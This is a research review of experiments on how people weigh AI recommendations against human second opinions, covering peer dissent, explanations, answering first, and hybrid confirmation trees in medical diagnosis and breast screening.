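When a peer disagreed with the AI, people's reliance on it fell by 14 to 20 points if the AI was right and by 20 to 30 points if it was wrong. They were therefore only slightly better than indiscriminate in how they responded to disagreement. A peer's agreement never made them significantly more likely to follow the AI. When the AI was wrong, they followed it less even if a peer agreed with it, perhaps because disagreements on other reviews had lowered their trust in it.

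The peers' dissents were not equally good evidence. The paper gives each group's rate of agreement with the AI separately for the reviews it got right and the ones it got wrong. The last two columns below follow from those rates:

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Dissented when it was right | Dissented when it was wrong | Chance the AI was wrong after a dissent | Peers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
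| 77% | 18% | 40% | 43% | 72% |
| 51% | 49% | 53% | 27% | 52% |
| 30% | 69% | 73% | 26% | 42% |

Before any second opinion, the AI had a 25% chance of being wrong. That chance barely changed when the peers in the last two rows disagreed with the AI, yet people reacted to those disagreements about as strongly as to the informative ones. They apparently didn't know how accurate the peers were, since a survey at the end asked them to guess.

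These figures help explain why accuracy didn't improve. When the most agreeable peers dissented, people became 20 percentage points less likely to follow a correct AI verdict and 24 points less likely to follow a wrong one. Such dissent would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than 45% of the cases where these peers dissented, and it was wrong in 43%. For the peers who agreed 30% of the time, the AI would have had to be wrong in more than 32% of those cases, and it was wrong in 26%.

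A better way to choose dissenters could therefore improve decisions even if people remained this undiscriminating. For that to happen, the algorithm would have to be wrong in at least a third to a half of the cases where the chosen expert contradicted it. Nobody has measured how often it is wrong in such cases when experts are chosen by influence.

### Whether the adviser is a person

The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the effects depended on the opinion coming from a person. It reused the peers' verdicts, but some participants were told that these verdicts came from another AI. The stated source did not significantly affect over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy.

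Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. In one of these two groups, the opinions usually agreed with the AI and were presented as coming from another AI. In the other, they usually disagreed and were presented as coming from people. Because the two groups differed in both respects, the result suggests that routine second opinions can do some harm, more than it suggests a problem with particular combinations.

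Other research mostly agrees about the effect of the advice's source. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines data in which people stated a belief, received advice labelled as human or AI, and then stated their belief again. People revised their beliefs in much the same way under either label.

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, asked 60 people to diagnose imaginary patients from one symptom and up to three colleagues' diagnoses. Some colleagues were supposedly human and others AI, and each was right two thirds of the time. Participants treated both kinds as similarly good evidence, although they gave the humans some extra weight. In a second experiment, the colleagues differed in accuracy, and participants saw each one's accuracy. The extra weight for humans disappeared, but participants gave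 the advice less weight than Bayes' rule would justify. A hospital that displays each colleague's track record beside their opinion can't assume that physicians will combine the two correctly.

Neither finding shows that an AI could replace the second expert. The relabelled verdicts in the film-review experiment were still human judgements, with human errors. A real second AI might make many of the same mistakes as the AI it was checking.

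### Second opinions on request

In the first two experiments, many second opinions contradicted the AI on reviews it had judged correctly. Lu, Wang and Yin reasoned that people might see fewer of these wrong opinions if second opinions appeared only on request. In their third experiment, some of the 336 participants could press a button to request a peer's verdict. The peers agreed with the AI either often or rarely.

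Only 31 people (34%) in the group with agreeable peers and 44 (39%) in the other group ever asked for a second opinion. Those who did asked slightly more often about reviews the AI got wrong than about reviews it got right. The rates were 51% and 47% in the group with agreeable peers, and 43% and 37% in the other group. The difference was not significant at the usual level, even with both groups combined.

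As before, under-reliance was higher among all those who had the button than among those who didn't, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Over-reliance was lower, but this time the difference was not significant.

An exploratory analysis of the people who asked for a second opinion at least once gave an encouraging result. They had less education and less programming knowledge than those who never asked, so Lu, Wang and Yin matched each of them with a similar person from the control group. Among the 31 whose peers often agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 whose peers seldom agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

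This is weaker support for requested opinions than it may seem, because matching on education, age and similar facts can't remove every difference between people who ask for help and people who don't. The reported averages also imply that under-reliance was about 20% among the 31 who asked and 21% among their matches. Yet under-reliance rose significantly in their group as a whole, so the rise must have come largely from people who never saw a second opinion. Seeing the button may have made them think the AI was unreliable, or the groups may have differed by chance.

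### How much applies to a recommended dissenter

Lu, Wang and Yin chose these peers for their overall rate of agreement with the AI, but an expert recommended for one case might agree with the algorithm on most others. The peers who agreed 30% of the time could have been right on at most 55% of the reviews, by the accuracy bound derived earlier, and they were right on fewer than half, so a hospital would have no reason to consult such people.

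However, the colposcopy result suggests that a physician who uses a recommender could still receive dissent about as often as the people with those peers did. If frequent dissent generally lowers people's trust in an algorithm, a recommender could cause the same problem even with much better experts. Consulting the recommender only occasionally would reduce this risk.

The participants also spent only about five to eight seconds on each review on average, although the reviews were 280 to 300 words long and would take most people at least a minute to read. Many can't have read more than a few lines. They were probably comparing two verdicts without much of an opinion of their own, whereas a physician has usually examined the patient.

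Finally, the peers gave only their verdicts, so these experiments could not test the value of a colleague's reasons.

### Whether reasons help

Experiments that added reasons to a recommendation used explanations from an AI, with mixed results. *From Text to Trust* (2025) compared people who received only an AI's recommendation with people who also saw a language model's written analysis of the case. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw it all at once or in stages.

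Fluent explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. In Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. A correct AI suggestion raised their accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 points with one from a language model. A wrong suggestion lowered it by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one. The explanations for wrong suggestions often cited real signs of melanoma that were only faintly visible or open to interpretation, so an untrained person would have had trouble rejecting them.

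Reasons seem more useful when the decision-maker can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players answered questions in teams, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. By analogy, a colleague who can point to something in the photograph should help a physician more than one who only describes a general impression. But the players also trusted superficial features, such as the presence of quotations, that did not predict whether an AI was right.

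A trial with physicians had better results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians difficult written cases. One group worked through each case alone, then received an AI's own diagnosis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs, with comments on both. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI scored higher than the physicians did alone, so the trial can't separate the effect of the summary from the effect of receiving good advice.

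### Whether experts respond differently

Trained people are not reliably better than others at deciding when to reject an algorithm's assessment. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. The evidence was also mixed on whether experts act on AI advice differently from non-experts.

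Some experts hold too firmly to their own view. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners assessed cases of Barrett's oesophagus, an abnormal lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct indications from the AI in nearly 16% of cases, and the experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow it. A colleague who disagreed with the AI would strengthen that reluctance. Other physicians rely too heavily on the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of how people learn from treatment outcomes, found that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

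Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about expertise. They also asked 153 primary care physicians to name a skin disease from a photograph, and found that wrong AI suggestions barely affected the physicians' accuracy. But the task was so hard that, without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy had little room to fall, so the result is weak evidence that they could resist bad advice.

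### Recording a provisional answer first

A common suggestion for reducing over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise their answer.

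Radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less influenced by it. They agreed with the AI on 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% for radiologists who did not answer first. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right, so overall accuracy was almost the same. They seldom changed an answer after seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of 10,560 assessments, which is about 5% of the assessments where they had initially disagreed with the AI.

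They also seemed less inclined to consult anybody else. For each finding, the radiologists indicated whether they would want a colleague's opinion if they met the case at work. The table covers findings that the radiologist had marked as present and the AI had not flagged:

| | Saw the AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| All such findings | 11% | 6% |
| Critical findings, which need immediate care | 22% | 9% |

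The pattern reversed when a radiologist and the AI both marked a finding as present. Of those who saw the AI's assessment from the start, 1% wanted a colleague's opinion, compared with 3% of those who had answered first. Seeing the AI's assessment from the start seems to have made disagreement with it a reason to consult somebody.

These differences are uncertain. The standard errors for the critical findings are 7 and 6 percentage points, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of 13 points. Some radiologists never wanted a second opinion, and the consultations were hypothetical, so nobody had to interrupt a colleague. The possible drawback still matters for a recommender, because if a hospital asks physicians to answer first so that they think independently, they may rarely ask for the dissenter's name.

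### Which order is more accurate

Larger studies have found little difference in accuracy between people who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and people who see it first. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the suggestion, then let everyone answer again. Final accuracy differed by about half a percentage point among the public and two points among the physicians, and neither difference was significant. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 85% and those who worked alone first scored 82%, which was also not a significant difference. However, the physicians who had the AI from the start did score 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

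Groups with similar average results may make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues report that seeing the AI's assessment first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. They call people deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Seeing the AI's assessment first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 percentage points among the public, which was not significant, and by 19 points among physicians who received a language model's explanations.

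The figure for physicians is hard to interpret. Each physician saw only two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. Their unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so about three in four would be expected to get all of those cases wrong without the AI. These physicians would count as deferential even if they had ignored the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study written after *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, concludes that physicians' ability to catch an AI's errors depends on thinking for themselves first, but the evidence for that is suggestive at best.

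The order in which opinions are given may affect the adviser too. Everett and colleagues noticed that when the AI received a physician's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis seemed to draw on them. A colleague who sees the algorithm's label before giving an opinion could be swayed in the same way. Any agreement would then partly reflect the label's influence, which is one reason to have people judge a case independently before comparing answers.

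### Dissent among several advisers

A physician may hear from more than one adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right in 70% of the cases. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, saw the AIs' predictions and explanations, and then answered again.

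With three AIs, the panel was either unanimous or split two to one. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Kept a correct answer: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer: one dissenter | Switched to a correct answer: unanimous panel | Switched to a correct answer: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
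| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI made people much more willing to keep their own answer, whether or not they should have. Their final answers were no more accurate with a dissenter than without one, and on the income task they were significantly less accurate. The comparison is somewhat biased against dissent, because cases that divide the AIs are probably harder. When five AIs split three to two, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

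In every case in the table, the dissenting AI agreed with the participant. Likewise, a recommended dissenter would often agree with the physician who consults them. If she doubts a "refer" label, she already leans towards not referring, so an expert who contradicts the label will agree with her. This agreement may give her the confidence to reject a correct label.

The results from the trivia players suggest that this effect can be strong. Gor and colleagues found that when one of the two AIs repeated a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to accept a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this, so expertise may not solve the problem.

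An expert who disagrees with the label really challenges only a physician who is inclined to accept it. A physician inclined to reject the label would learn more from the strongest case in its favour, which she could get by asking the expert whose influence most supports it. To choose between these two experts, a recommender would need the physician's provisional answer. The hospital would then have to accept the risk, found by Fogliato and colleagues, that people who commit to an answer may be less willing to consult anyone.

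People sometimes choose advisers who challenge them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who asked for advice tended to choose an AI adviser that appealed to their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values favoured. A physician might likewise accept a challenge more readily from a colleague who shares her priorities. However, the experiment measured which adviser people chose, and advice that people welcome can still be wrong.

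No published study appears to have tested influence-based recommendations on real decisions. To isolate their value, researchers would have to compare the recommended expert with a randomly chosen colleague on cases whose correct answers they could verify independently.

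## Letting a second expert settle a disagreement

A physician who asks for a second opinion still has to decide how much weight to give it, and people often do this badly. A hospital could avoid the problem by letting the second expert make the decision. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. So every final answer is one that at least one person chose.

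### Accuracy and cost

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derived how accurate the procedure is and how many people it needs. As before, let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *e* the chance that each person is, and suppose that their errors are independent. For a yes-or-no question, the final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: *ea*
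- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: *e*(1 − *a*)*e*
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1 − *e*)*ae*

If the AI and both people are 80% accurate, these come to 64%, 12.8% and 12.8%, so the tree is right 89.6% of the time. It always uses one person and adds a second only after a disagreement, so the average number of people per case is

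- 1 + *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*a*

which is 1.32 in this example. Three people voting would also be right 89.6% of the time, but they would need 2.32 people per case even if the third voted only when the first two differed. Subtracting one accuracy formula from the other shows that the tree beats the three-person vote by 2*e*(1 − *e*)(*a* − *e*). It is therefore more accurate whenever the AI is more accurate than a single person. With a 90% accurate AI, the advantage is 3.2 percentage points.

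Beating the AI alone is harder. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both people contradict it, so the tree improves on the AI if two people correct it together more often than they mislead together:

- (1 − *a*)*e*² > *a*(1 − *e*)²

Two people who are each 80% accurate can improve on any AI that is right less than 94% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. If the second person repeats the first person's answer half the time, the limit falls to 86%.

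### Tests against panels and the AI alone

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets of people's judgments. Two covered diagnosing skin cancer, each from a different kind of photograph. One covered spotting deepfake videos, one covered predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, and two came from competitions to forecast world events. The researchers combined the recorded answers of every possible pair of people with an AI's answer.

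The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority on all six datasets, by between 2.3 percentage points for rearrests and 10.4 for photographs taken with a dermatologist's magnifier, and it used 28% to 44% fewer people. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on every dataset. In five of the six, people's answers correlated more closely with one another's than with the AI's, so the second person was less able to correct the first.

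An organisation that cared only about accuracy on cases like these would therefore let the AI decide. Berger and colleagues still argue for the tree, because the law often requires a person to be accountable and because an AI can fail in ways that its past results don't predict.

The tree also lets an organisation choose which errors to risk. If a hospital sets the AI to recommend referral very readily, one doctor's agreement will usually be enough to refer a patient, but if the AI rarely recommends referral, both doctors will usually have to agree to refer the patient. In each dataset, at least one setting found more true positives and produced fewer false alarms than a three-person vote.

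### A tiebreaker compared with AI advice

Most organisations use AI as an adviser and let one person decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included examining skin lesions, classifying growths seen during colonoscopy and judging news headlines. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), although in four datasets the interval for the difference included zero.

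The two arrangements differ only in how they settle a disagreement between the first person and the AI:

| When they disagree, the AI is | Share of all cases | Tiebreaker gives the right answer | Advised person gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| Wrong | 13% | 47% | 80% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, which helped them when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. A tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend. By these figures, using a tiebreaker gains about 7.8 points of accuracy in the first row and loses about 4.3 in the second, for a net gain of 3.5. The measured average is slightly higher and comes from a separate statistical model.

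Tiebreakers were only slightly better than advised people at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. If the AI had been right in half of the disagreements, tiebreakers would have settled 59% of them correctly and advised people 57%. The tree did better mainly because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements and tiebreakers accepted its answer more often. If both groups accepted right and wrong AI answers at the same rates as before, AI advice would work better than the tree where the AI was right in fewer than 47% of its disagreements with staff.

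The tree was also usually more accurate than AI advice that came with an explanation. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of explained advice, and it was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time in that task, but unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a human tiebreaker was little better than a coin toss.

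The tree used between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case, while the advised people worked alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person. A fairer test would also give advised people a colleague to consult when they disagreed with the AI.

Both studies also simulated their pairings by reusing answers that people had given separately, so nobody acted as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would probably know that somebody had disagreed with the AI, and might take more care or try to guess who was right. The first person might take less care, knowing that a colleague would settle any dispute. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) also warns that simulations can underestimate how many disagreements will need settling.

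### How much the tiebreaker's skill matters

When errors are independent, the tree's accuracy rises linearly with the tiebreaker's. If the first person and the AI are each 80% accurate, they disagree on 32% of cases, so each extra 10 percentage points of accuracy in the tiebreaker adds 3.2 points to the tree's. The tree is 94.4% accurate with a tiebreaker who is right 95% of the time, but 80% accurate with one who guesses at random, which is no better than the first person or the AI alone.

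Berger and colleagues measured the effect in the five studies where the same people had answered both with and without advice. They divided the people in each dataset into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained or lost compared with giving the first person AI advice:

| First person's accuracy | Tiebreaker from the lowest third | Tiebreaker from the middle third | Tiebreaker from the highest third |
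|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle third | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Highest third | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

If the tiebreaker is weak, the tree performs worse than ordinary advice, no matter who answers first. The researchers suggest reserving the most skilled people for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases.

The table probably overstates how much a hospital could gain by doing so. The researchers ranked people on the same answers they then used to score the tree. In one of the skin-cancer studies, each dermatologist had assessed only about 15 lesions, so some of those in the highest third probably got there by luck. A hospital would have to choose its tiebreakers by their past results, and any luck in those results would not carry over to new patients.

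### Second readers in medicine

Pathologists used second opinions to settle difficult cases long before they had AI, and two large simulations show how much the result depends on who gives the second opinion. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used readings of 240 breast biopsies by 115 pathologists, combined in threes. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third reading settled it, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis counted.

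A single pathologist's diagnosis differed from an expert panel's 24.7% of the time. Getting a second opinion on every case reduced this rate to 18.1%. When all the readers were pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week, second opinions reduced the rate from 21.5% to 14.3%.

The choice of cases for a second opinion also affected errors. Most American laboratories with a policy on second opinions required them for new diagnoses of invasive cancer, where pathologists already agreed well. Limiting second opinions to those cases did not significantly change the error rate (23.9%). Getting a second opinion whenever the first pathologist wanted one or a policy required one lowered the rate to 19.2%, close to the rate when every case got a second opinion. Second opinions also reduced errors somewhat in cases where the first pathologist had not wanted one.

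Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, did the same for moles and melanomas, with 187 pathologists. Some were dermatopathologists, who have special training or certification in skin disease, and the rest were general pathologists.

| First reader | Second reader | Third reader, if needed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
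| General | None | None | 52.8% |
| General | General | General | 50.1% |
| General | General | Dermatopathologist | 46.0% |
| General | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 40.7% |
| Dermatopathologist | None | None | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 36.7% |

A general pathologist backed by two specialists did no better than one specialist working alone. If a hospital has an expert who is much better at a certain kind of case, it may be simpler to send those cases to her first than to have her settle disagreements.

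The general pathologists' errors also show that a second reader can fix only some kinds of mistake. They rated lesions as too serious 6.1% of the time, and adding more general pathologists reduced this to 2.9%. But they rated lesions as too mild 46.7% of the time, and the extra readers left this almost unchanged at 47.1%. Second readers confirmed the mistakes that most of their colleagues shared, so they corrected only the ones that few people made.

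The cases in both test sets were harder overall than those pathologists normally see, so the error rates are higher than in everyday practice. Panels of three experienced pathologists decided the correct answers, so specialists may have matched the skin panel partly because they had learned the same conventions.

Breast screening offers a more realistic test of the tree. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and in many services another reader, called an arbitrator, settles disagreements. Replacing the second radiologist with an AI turns this into a hybrid confirmation tree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this change on past mammograms, with real readers as arbitrators, in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. According to the abstract, which appears in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic,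 pronostic*, the study covered 50,000 women, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, and the new arrangement was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, at finding cancers or clearing healthy women.

The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women who were diagnosed with cancer before or at their next screening. In the ten-dataset comparison, tiebreakers also rejected 29% of the correct AI answers that reached them.

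Settling disagreements also takes up experts' time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that using AI as the second reader cut ordinary human readings by 46.4% but increased arbitration readings by 60.3%, for an estimated 32.1% reduction in total reading time. That estimate counts each arbitration as five ordinary readings, so a service whose arbitrators work faster would save more time. If only the service's most senior doctors can arbitrate, they could still end up busier.

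### When the tiebreaker is a predicted dissenter

Using someone predicted to disagree with the AI as the tiebreaker would defeat the purpose of the tree. A case reaches the tiebreaker only if the first person has contradicted the AI, so on a yes-or-no question, a tiebreaker who also contradicts the AI must agree with the first person. If the tiebreaker always contradicts the AI, the first person's answer always stands. When everyone is 80% accurate, the tree's accuracy then falls from 89.6% to 80%, although it still uses 1.32 people per case.

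Forecasts of disagreement are seldom certain, so a more general formula is useful. Let *u* be the chance that the tiebreaker upholds the AI's answer when it is right, and *v* the chance that she rejects it when it is wrong. The tree's accuracy is then

- *ea* + (1 − *e*)*a* × *u* + *e*(1 − *a*) × *v*

With a first person and an AI who are each 80% accurate, this equals 0.64 + 0.16(*u* + *v*). The last two rows of the table use the two invented doctors from the earlier discussion of predictable dissent:

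| Tiebreaker | Upholds a right answer (*u*) | Rejects a wrong answer (*v*) | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colleague, 80% accurate | 80% | 80% | 89.6% |
| Always contradicts the AI | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Always agrees with the AI | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Contradicts it 72% of the time, right or wrong | 28% | 72% | 80% |
| Contradicts it more often when it is wrong | 40% | 90% | 84.8% |

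Even the last doctor, whose dissent is informative, is a worse tiebreaker than an ordinary colleague. The loss could be larger in practice, because AIs are often more accurate than the people who use them. In the ten datasets, a tiebreaker who always contradicted the AI would have left accuracy at about 69%, the same as the first person alone. With the real answers, it would have been about 77%.

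A physician who can choose the tiebreaker could use the recommender to win disputes with the AI by picking the colleague most likely to contradict it. A hospital that adopts the tree should therefore assign tiebreakers by a fixed rule, such as a rota of people with good records on disputed cases.

### Errors on which the first person and the AI agree

An expert who is predicted to disagree could be more useful on the cases that never reach a tiebreaker. When the first person and the AI are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer and the tree accepts it. If both are 80% accurate and their errors are independent, this happens in 4% of cases.

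Across the ten datasets, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases. The first person disagreed with it in some of these, amounting to 13% of all cases, so both were wrong in roughly 10%. The two agreed in about 66% of all cases, so about 15% of their shared answers were wrong. A second expert who settles only disagreements cannot correct these shared errors, so even a perfect one could not have raised overall accuracy above about 90%.

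Asking an ordinary colleague to check these cases may not help much, because she may make the same mistake. In the following invented example, a doctor and an AI agree on 1,000 cases and are wrong on 150 of them. The hospital could ask either of two colleagues to check all 1,000:

| Colleague | Objects when the shared answer is wrong | Objects when it is right | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
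| Same training as the first doctor | 30% | 10% | 45 | 85 |
| Different training, and a predicted dissenter | 70% | 20% | 105 | 170 |

The dissenter catches more than twice as many errors, and a slightly larger share of her objections are justified (38% compared with 35%). Both results come from her different training. If she objected to 70% of the cases regardless of whether the shared answer was right, she would catch the same 105 errors but raise 595 false alarms.

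The hospital would need a new rule for acting on her objections, because she would always lose a simple vote two to one. It could return the case to the first doctor with her reasons, or send it to a specialist. Either would add work, but the hospital could reduce it by using the forecasts to limit checks to cases where some colleague is likely to object.

It can take many additional reviews to find one error. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional human review. The readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, so a screening service might well consider them worthwhile. Nobody appears to have tested whether experts predicted to disagree would find errors at a higher rate.

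### Whether doctors should defer, overrule or ask

Ethicists disagree about whether a second doctor should settle these disputes. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three positions using an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of internal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor would rather give no treatment and monitor the patient closely.

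Some philosophers think the doctor should generally defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor has a duty to follow a system that knows more than she does, although they worry that this could make care less patient-centred. Grote and Berens consider deference reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated, and that the doctor may know things the AI doesn't, such as how the patient looks and which side effects they fear. The doctor also has to explain the decision to the patient. Grote and Berens' argument is weaker still if the experts disagreed with one another, since the label from a model trained on their pooled judgments may not show that they were split three to two.

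By contrast, the EU's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for people to be able to override an AI. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle when a doctor should do so, and that someone who distrusts algorithms may reject good advice. They cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously hurt. The ten-dataset comparison gives this objection more support, because people advised by an AI rejected its answer in 66% of the disagreements where it was right.

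Kempt and Nagel proposed the third position in 2022. Under their "rule of disagreement", a doctor whose diagnosis differs from the AI's must get a second opinion from another doctor. Two doctors can give each other reasons and share responsibility, which they think a doctor and an AI cannot do as equals. Pozzi and colleagues raise several objections:

- A second opinion takes time, and a patient with a blood clot may need treatment quickly.
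- The second doctor may recommend yet another treatment, which adds to the disagreement.
- She may have the same biases as the first doctor.
- The rule treats agreement as safe, although the doctor and the AI may both be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "false confirmation", and warn that it can make doctors more confident in a mistake.

The first objection matters much less in screening, where a result can usually wait a day. The second objection is more serious for the tree than for Kempt and Nagel's rule, because the tree can only choose between two answers. The doctor in the example might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had suggested at first.

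The tree also leaves out the exchange of reasons that Kempt and Nagel value. The second doctor decides, and if she agrees with the AI, the treating doctor may have to carry out a decision despite thinking it is wrong. Berger and colleagues say that the tree preserves accountability because a person approves every decision, but that person may never have met the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure suits every disagreement. They want the doctor to first work out whether her disagreement with the AI is about the evidence, how much weight it deserves, or which risks are acceptable. This is persuasive for treatment choices, where the patient's wishes matter and a compromise is often possible, but less so for thousands of yes-or-no readings, because it relies on individual judgement, which people given advice used poorly in the ten datasets. A hospital could reasonably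 use the tree for screening images and leave treatment decisions to discussion between the doctors and the patient.
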